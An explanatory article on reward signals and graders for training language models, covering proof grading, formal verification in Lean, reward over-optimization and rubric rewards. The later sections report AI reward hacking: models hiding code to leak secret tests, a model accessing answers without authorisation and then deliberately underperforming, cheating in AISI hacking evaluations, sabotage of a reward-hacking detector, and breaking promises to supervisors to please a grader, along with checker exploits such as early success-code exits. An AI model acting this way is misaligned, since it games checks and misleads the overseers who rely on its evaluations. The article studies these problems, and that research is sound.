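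Later models do far better. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which was held after their training cutoffs. A proof earned 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step was missing. A different model audited each proof, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 completed the whole contest. The group behind *Proof or Bluff?* has retired its olympiad tests, including USAMO 2026, citing saturation and the risk that models have seen the problems (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026).

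The best models have also become much less likely to claim to have proved something they haven't. Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader doesn't need to follow the mathematics. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses. In 77 it identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it said it could not find a proof. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model overall, scored between 58% and 64% on three monthly editions, below the 67% that a model would have scored by always saying it could not find a proof.

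This progress shows that the weaknesses of 2025 were not permanent. It is unclear what removed them, because developers rarely publish enough about their training and some, including DeepSeek, now reward proofs as well as answers.

### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts at each problem. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base models' successes after many attempts were right answers with bad reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. Suppose 10 of 1,024 attempts at a problem have the right answer, but only one of those also has correct reasoning. The ordinary pass@128 is then about 74%, while CoT-Pass@128 is 12.5%.

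DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by RL on answers. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with it under ordinary Pass@K, but the RL-trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training cutoff. The two models differed little on two easier sets of problems, which the base model could already solve properly within a few attempts, and the RL-trained model showed no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

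Wen and colleagues also repeated the RL training and tracked the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. It rose from the start of training, as their theorem predicts, but more slowly than accuracy on the hard training problems. After 180 training steps, most attempts at the easier problems reached the right answer, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Answer rewards seem to stop improving reasoning once the answers are right, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses that all have the right answer.

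A newer benchmark, ReasoningMath-Plus, is meant to measure how often finished models reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (*Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, 2026) wrote 150 problems, each with a short list of the intermediate conclusions that a solution needs. Fourteen models produced 2,100 solutions, and 996 had the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro judged each step against the list, and a formula converted these judgments into a score out of 10. Of the 996 solutions with the right answer, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less, and Zheng and colleagues call these lucky guesses.

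That percentage depends heavily on the scoring formula. The score starts with the share of valid steps, then loses up to 3 points if the number of steps differs from the reference and up to 5 for an early error. Suppose a solution has ten steps, twice as many as the reference, and the judge rejects only the first. Its score starts at 9, loses 3 for length and 5 for the early error, and ends at 1. So one mistaken verdict could cause a sound but long solution to be counted as a "lucky guess", while a solution with a real error near the end may score well above 3 and not be counted.

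### How far can the graders be trusted?

All of these measurements except the 2025 expert grading relied on a language model to judge the mathematics or, in the case of the false statements, the model's claims. Petrov and colleagues tested whether models could have replaced their experts. They gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of grading. These are some of the average totals out of 42:

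| Solutions by | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

As a grader, o3-mini gave QwQ the highest marks of all the models and gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as the experts did (19.5 against 0.9). The marks from o4-mini were closer to the experts', but it favoured OpenAI's models, giving their solutions an estimated 41% more points.

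Newer graders are better but still fall short of experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems, producing 48 solutions. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for identical marks and 0 for chance, and that penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size. Two experts agreed at 0.76. Models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. The test is small and doesn't include the newest models, but the researchers know where the errors are because they planted them.

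When Gemini 3 Pro, the judge in ReasoningMath-Plus, graded each solution once, its agreement with the experts was only 0.45, and its scores were an average of 1.35 points out of 7 too high. Zheng and colleagues had chosen it because its scores correlated best with people's. The correlation was 0.64, so its scores account for about 41% of the variation in the human scores. It agreed better with people when it did not have the list of required conclusions, perhaps because the list led it to reject other valid approaches.

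The judge for CoT-Pass@K was smaller still, with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution, tried three rules for combining the verdicts, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Wrong approvals add up over many attempts. If a model produces 20 flawed solutions with the right answer and the judge has a 10% chance of approving each, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through. Wrong approvals would help the base model at high K, so they can't easily explain why it stayed behind. Wrong rejections are a greater concern, because the judge was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and may have rejected base-model solutions for being brief or unfamiliar in style.

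Even experts can disagree about what counts as a correct proof. In First Proof, a test on research problems, the organizers accepted proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws, as journals often do. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, some answers were borderline by that standard, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

### Training a grader, a check on the grader and a prover

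DeepSeekMath-V2 bases the reward on the written proof itself. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from contests and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. The researchers then used RL to train a grader that lists a proof's faults and scores it. The grader's reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the experts' score.

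This reward had the same weakness as an answer check, because the grader could give a bad proof the right score while listing faults that weren't there. So the researchers had experts mark the grader's reports and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. Multiplying the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's mark raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grader's scores less accurate. But those quality figures came from the meta-verifier, so they aren't independent evidence.

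The prover writes a proof and then an assessment of its own work. If both are in the required format, its reward is

0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-assessment)

where accuracy is again 1 minus the gap between the two scores. Suppose the grader gives the proof 0. A prover that claims a perfect proof gets nothing, while one that admits the failure and explains it well gets 0.24. If the proof deserves 0.5, a good and honest assessment brings the total to 0.62, compared with at most 0.50 for claiming perfection. Only a proof that the grader considers complete, together with an accurate assessment, earns 1. The prover therefore does best by finding and fixing faults before it submits.

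As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the grader needs new training examples. To label a new proof, the system runs the grader many times and has the meta-verifier check each report of a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or dropped from the dataset. This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

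For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

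Repeated checks work well only for flaws that the grader can sometimes detect. If each check has a 5% chance of catching a flaw, independently of the others, the flaw survives 64 checks about 4% of the time. At 1%, it survives 53% of the time, and a flaw that the grader never detects always survives. The experts' marks suggest that such flaws were uncommon on these contests. The scores also show that the approach works, but not how much of the success came from grading proofs, because Shao and colleagues compare their model with other companies' models and not with the same base model trained only on answers. The grader also reads the finished proof, which may not reflect how the model found it.

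### Proofs that a program can check

Proofs written in a formal language don't need a learned grader. In a proof assistant such as Lean, both the theorem and its proof are code, and a small program checks that each inference follows from the rules of logic, rejecting the proof if any inference fails. The flawed shirt solution would fail at its first line, because no valid derivation leads to "25% of 40 is 15". Because a single pass-or-fail result covers every step, the choice between outcome and process supervision largely disappears.

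A proof checker's result can serve as an RL reward for problems with no numerical answer, and a policy can't earn that reward with an argument that has a gap. The result can also provide labels for training other graders. The survey *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes FOVER, which trains PRMs on step labels from formal verification tools. Credit assignment remains difficult if the reward depends only on whether the whole proof passed, but the checker can also report where the proof failed.

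Automatic proof checking now extends to research-level mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues gave models formal statements of 53 new results from recent research papers and asked for proofs in Lean. The June edition included the claim that, in 12 dimensions, there are infinitely many different ways to arrange 840 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 25 of the 53 statements (47.2%) and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 19 (35.8%). Lean checks the proofs, so the scores don't depend on how generous a grader is, and no expert had to do the substantial work of reviewing 25 research-level proofs.

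Formal proof is also harder to produce. GPT-6.1 Sol got 91.5% of that month's research questions right when it only had to give a final answer. Those questions differ from the ones that required a formal proof, so the gap in scores doesn't measure how often its answers rest on bad reasoning. For the formal proofs, the researchers also kept only results they thought could reasonably be proved in Lean. Without that selection, models scored close to zero.

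A checked proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another rounds down, so 25/100 is 0. Someone who writes the shirt problem in natural numbers could reduce the discount to zero, and Lean would accept a proof that the customer pays $35. If the assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of anything. Dekoninck and colleagues use a tool that stops models from changing the meaning of the statement they have to prove, but it can't check whether the original statement was right. GPT-6 Astra helped them prepare the September edition, and a person experienced in Lean compared each statement with the claim in the paper. Reading one statement takes much less work than reading a long proof, but it still requires understanding both the mathematics and the code.

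Translating ordinary written reasoning is harder still. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) had models translate solutions to MATH problems into Coq, another proof assistant, and used the result to judge whether each solution contained an error. These judgments were right for only 2.2% to 6.8% of solutions, while a language model reading the original text was right about 90% of the time. The models were from 2024, and newer ones would surely translate better. But written solutions leave out steps that a reader fills in, and the translator has to supply them without also correcting the mistakes it is supposed to expose.

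Zhou and Zhang raised accuracy to between 92% and 96% by using a looser formal language, in which a language model judges each step with help from algebra and logic software. However, this reintroduces a grader that can be wrong. Outside mathematics and software, there is often no suitable formal statement to check. Lean can check that a drug dose follows from a formula and a patient's weight, but someone has to decide whether the formula is appropriate for that patient.

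## Which signals hold up under hard training?

A proof checker is an unusual source of reward because a policy can rarely satisfy it without producing a valid proof. Most other signals are proxies that only approximate what developers want. A proxy may rank ordinary responses well but become misleading once a policy is trained to score highly on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Over-optimization means training against a proxy for so long that the true quality of responses falls.

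### Why quality rises and then falls

Random error explains part of the problem. Suppose a reward model's score is the response's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both vary equally. If a response scores 3 points above average, its true quality will on average be only 1.5 points above, because high scores partly reflect lucky errors. More generally,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

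where both quality and score are measured from their averages. Errors of this kind make the real improvement smaller than the measured one. But a higher score still means a better response on average, so they can't explain why quality would fall.

Quality can fall when the policy moves away from the text that the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model will learn to favour length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in those comparisons, and eventually the extra words make them worse. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* explains that a policy keeps producing new text as it trains, so the reward model has to extrapolate further and further.

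Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge responses at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from InstructGPT, instead of human judges. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model and used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, using either best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

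The gold model's score, R, depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the formulas that fitted best were

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects the initial benefit of optimizing and β how strongly the proxy's errors eat into it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N. The true reward rises to 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, then declines, and is back at zero by a distance of 5. The proxy's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see no sign of trouble.

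In this example, best-of-N peaks at about 1,400 samples per question. Returning to zero would take about 200 billion samples, which nobody would reach in practice. RL has no such natural limit, because each update starts from the policy the previous update produced.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-N using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher true rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize sooner.

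The KL penalty used in RLHF slowed the policy's movement away from the initial model, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. Its effect was therefore much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Fresh comparisons look more promising. If developers split training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the RL formula implies an extra true reward of βd log k. With β at 0.5 and a distance d of 2.7, four rounds would add about 1.9. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

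The experiment also leaves out errors that arise when people are fooled, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand from OpenAI's early work on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

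### Later tests of the curve

These experiments used GPT-3 models, but later work has found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, and the RL formula fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimization.

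Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much the number of comparisons matters, which the 2022 formulas had left open. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 responses per prompt.

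That peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from about 2.5 to 3.6, and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would raise it only to 4.3. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

Their theory gives a reason for these diminishing returns. If good responses are like high draws from a bell curve, the best draw improves very slowly as the number of draws increases, and the comparisons limit how many draws a developer can tell apart. The true improvement is at most

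σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Developers should therefore let a policy drift only slightly further when they collect many more comparisons.

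Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a reweighting of existing responses that imitates ideal RL, but did not train a policy. The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain because a plain logarithm fitted some of their results about as well as the square root of a logarithm.

### How each signal fails

Preference models tend to overvalue features that usually accompany good answers. In other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. When the 2024 study of DPO added a length correction, over-optimization continued and may have worsened, presumably because the policies could still exploit other features. Preference models can also reward agreement with the user, which encourages sycophancy.

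*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that policies could earn high rewards from some process reward models (PRMs) by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. As with rewards for the level of progress, adding up positive scores lets a policy increase its total reward with useless steps. The researchers addressed this by limiting the total reward a solution could collect. Scoring every step at zero or below creates the opposite problem, because a policy can avoid penalties by writing as few steps as possible.

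Answer checkers and unit tests fail when a program can pass them without solving the task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. One kind computes the expected answer from the same data it gives the submitted program. If the task is to add up a list of prices, the program can empty the list and return 0. The checker then adds up the empty list, also gets 0, and accepts the answer.

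Similar exploits occur outside purpose-built collections. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. The paper also cites a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious.

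Developers can fix a faulty checker once they know how it is being exploited, and the fix applies to every later attempt. A learned grader's errors are harder to find and repair because they are spread across its parameters. But exploiting a checker can earn full marks for worthless work, whereas a padded answer that fools a learned grader is often still partly useful.

### Are process rewards harder to game?

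Stuhlmüller and Byun expected process supervision, by which they meant people approving each step, to be harder to game than outcome supervision. DeepSeek found that using a process reward model as the reward led to reward hacking. These claims conflict less than they appear to, because DeepSeek trained against a learned model, whose errors a policy can exploit at every step.

Agrawal and colleagues show why even small PRM errors can matter. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each step's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the PRM's score for that step. Suppose a policy chooses a sound step 95% of the time and a flawed one 5% of the time, but the PRM scores them 0.7 and 0.9. If β is 0.05, the odds of choosing the flawed step over the sound one rise about 55-fold, and the policy ends up choosing the flawed step 74% of the time. Scoring a sound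 step too low does less harm if other sound steps are available.

The evidence on learned PRMs favours DeepSeek's warning, although later researchers have successfully trained policies with bounded step rewards. Attentive human raters may well be harder to fool, but they are too slow for training runs with millions of responses.

### How often leading models cheat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability, where a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target or probed the evaluation software. The cheating rate over 475 runs per model was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next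 Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An automated monitor found these cases and may have missed others.

More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI infers that the details of training matter a great deal, but its tests can't show which training signal is responsible. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning traces. When asked about it afterwards, they called it wrong in less than half of their answers.

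### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns one exploit may also learn to look for others. After EleutherAI fine-tuned OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on examples of hacking, the models more often used exploits they had not seen in training, whether or not anyone asked them to hack.

Anthropic found a broader effect in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. One trick was to exit the program with a success code before any test could fail.

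Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but much of its misbehaviour in agentic tasks remained.

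Preventing the cheating removed the source of the problem, and more varied safety training also helped. A third remedy was inoculation prompting, which uses instructions during RL that permit the model to exploit the tests. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't teach a model that it is a system that breaks rules. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting can still have unwanted effects on behaviour elsewhere.

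Anthropic deliberately told its model about the exploits and chose vulnerable tasks, so the study shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* partly supports the finding in a smaller model, Olmo-7b, which showed some misalignment after reward hacking, and more in a setting where it reasoned about the hack.

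### Siding with the grader

A model might go beyond particular tricks and learn to work out what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards good work, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do the task well. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their graders.

They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If f is one of the styles, the test measures

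rate of f when the grader wants it − rate of f when leadership wants it

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. Describing only the grader's preference did not work because models inferred that everyone else shared it.

The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The models' behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

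The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap in promise-breaking between the two beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

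Training models to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to hack its rewards. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The method doesn't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training given to released models, so their promise-breaking rates don't describe the o3 that people used.

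*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), an independent test posted on the forum LessWrong, applied the method to the published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and found no such effect. Rewarding checkable answers therefore does not inevitably increase a model's loyalty to the grader. The amount or variety of RL might explain the difference, but so might many other features of the two models.

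### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Varied training usually helps a model learn general skills, but guessing what a grader wants is also a general skill. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* offers a way to think about which habits spread. Borrowing from population genetics, it estimates how much each batch of GRPO strengthens a behaviour:

change = c × π × A

Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, A is their average advantage, and c is a constant for the training recipe. Reflection AI found that behaviour after SFT helps to predict behaviour after RL, but that its frequency can change greatly during RL. Taking the reward into account improved the predictions.

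Suppose a policy uses each of two habits in 10% of its responses. One is a trick with an advantage of 1 in a single environment and 0 elsewhere. The other is reasoning about the grader, which has an advantage of 0.3 everywhere. If c is 1, 100 batches in the trick's environment strengthen the trick by 10 and reasoning about the grader by 3. If the 100 batches instead come from 100 different environments, including the trick's, the trick gains only 0.1, while reasoning about the grader still gains 3. Habits also grow faster as they become more common, which this calculation leaves out.

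Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework for measuring such pressures. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if such reasoning is very rare at first.

The argument applies equally to honest general strategies, such as reading the task carefully and checking the work. Variety favours reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but it favours reward-seeking over honest work only if reward-seeking earns more, which happens wherever graders make mistakes that a model can anticipate. If graders are accurate, both strategies earn the same reward, so training does not push a model to abandon reward-seeking once it has learned it.

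### Approving steps in advance

Google DeepMind's MONA tries to remove the incentive for one kind of reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later exploit. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues change which rewards count towards each action. Ordinary RL credits an action at step t with all the rewards that follow:

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_H

where H is the last step. MONA credits it only with the immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

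rₜ + approvalₜ

The actual later results don't affect the action's reward.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary RL rewarded the tests if the later code passed, so the model learned to write tests that were too easy, and its code became less reliable. With MONA, a judge assessed the tests when the model wrote them. Easy tests no longer earned a higher reward, and the model did not learn to write them.

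However, MONA can't learn from successes the overseer failed to foresee. Suppose an overseer expects plan A to work better than plan B, but A succeeds 70% of the time and B 90%. Ordinary RL can discover that B is better, while MONA keeps reinforcing A. An overseer with ordinary human judgement would probably not have approved AlphaGo's Move 37. MONA therefore loses some performance whenever results contain useful information that the overseer lacks, and the loss is likely to grow as models become better than their overseers at planning.

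MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit within a single step, such as padding an answer to impress the judge. If a learned model provides the approval, a policy trained hard enough can over-optimize against that model too.

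## What can replace a checker on open-ended tasks?

MONA relies on an overseer's approval, and most advice, writing and research also needs a judge. Developers let models do most of this judging. A model's judgment is only as trustworthy as what it is based on, such as human labels, written rules, reference answers or a fact that a program can check.

### Principles in place of labels

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced one kind of human label with a short list of written principles. The researchers started with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They then had the model criticize each answer in light of a principle and rewrite it. For example, when a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app. It then criticized that answer because hacking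 would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and rewrote it to advise against hacking. The researchers collected four revisions per prompt, choosing one of 16 principles at random each time. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

The second stage works like RLHF, except that a model compares the replies for harmlessness. The model reads a conversation, two replies and a principle, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". It gives the probability that each reply is better. Bai and colleagues combined about 183,000 of these comparisons with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both and used it as the reward in RL.

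This signal gets its authority from the researchers who wrote the principles, the people who judged helpfulness, and whatever the judging model learned in pretraining about words like "ethical". Bai and colleagues chose the principles ad hoc and think a wider group should develop them in future. They argue that people can at least inspect the principles, whereas nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. Developers can also change a principle without collecting new labels.

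Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because the human labels came from a period when labelers often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In this test, Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained the model's objections. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a clearer target rather than better judging. With too much RL, the models also over-optimized and added stock phrases telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

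### Graders that reason before scoring

Bai and colleagues also let the judging model reason before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by naming one reply, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Keeping the probabilities between 40% and 60% worked better.

Newer graders are trained with RL to reason. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a grader that reads a question and two answers, writes an analysis and names the better answer. The reward is +1 if its choice matches the label and −1 otherwise, and the training data contain no examples of how to reason. This is RLVR applied to judging, since a program can check the choice against the label.

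But the label on a training pair may be only an opinion. The pairs came from existing preference datasets, from GPT-4o's judgments, and from problems where a program had marked one answer right and another wrong. The program-checked pairs made up only about an eighth of the training mixture for the 32-billion-parameter grader, and the 7-billion-parameter grader's mixture had none.

The researchers also trained graders on the same data to choose without reasoning first. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a test of reward models, reasoning before choosing raised accuracy from 90.9% to 98.3% for the larger grader and from 79.5% to 90.0% for the smaller one. But it also lowered the larger grader's accuracy on difficult chat questions from 85.1% to 81.1%, and the smaller one's accuracy on safety from 85.5% to 80.7%. On a separate test of human preferences, the larger grader's agreement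 with people rose only from 76.7% to 78.8%. Reasoning seems to help much more with problems that have to be worked out than with matters of taste.

### How accurate are model graders?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test for graders, with 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that earlier tests had not used. Five of its six domains cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, precise instructions and staying on topic. In these, a grader has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sixth domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good grader should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring "red" over "green".

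The best grader in the paper, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 averaged 79.5% and 76.5% as judges.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be good for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. The newer RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N performance well. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses, their RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

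A reward model's benchmark score is a weaker guide to how well it will work in RL. Malik and colleagues trained one policy with PPO against 17 different reward models. Reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies, while some of the highest-scoring ones barely helped. This was mainly because the unhelpful ones had been built from a different starting model than the policy. A reward model closely related to the policy may therefore train it better, but it also seems more likely to share the policy's mistakes.

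*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists other grader biases, including position bias, where a grader favours an answer because of where it appears, and self-preference, where a model favours its own writing. Judging each pair in both orders helps with position bias. Self-preference is harder to remove, and it may extend to related models, given the olympiad graders that overrated solutions from their own developer's models.

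The best models agree fairly well with experts on narrow questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on deciding whether medical and scientific answers met specific criteria. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 against human graders on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. That is about as well as human graders agree with each other.

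### A checklist for each request

Rubric rewards take advantage of this by splitting a broad judgement into narrow ones. People or models write a list of criteria for each prompt, and a judge decides which of them a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the basic formula:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, this is the same as RLVR.

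Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C, which needs urgent medical attention at that age. The weights below are the ones that Gunjal and colleagues use for essential, important and optional criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help now | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
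| Explains how to keep the baby comfortable | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.50** | **0.50** |

Both answers earn 1.0 of the 2.0 available points, so GRPO would treat them as equally good, although only Answer A says the baby should see a doctor. If the rubric had one more optional criterion that only Answer B met, Answer B would score 0.57 and Answer A 0.43.

Gunjal and colleagues had o3-mini and GPT-4o write the criteria, using a reference answer to each question as a stand-in for expert guidance. Sometimes the reference provides little guidance. One question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is only that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The model-written rubric adds six more criteria, including one for explaining what immulcifiers do.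 A response that questioned the word could score lower than one that confidently explained it.

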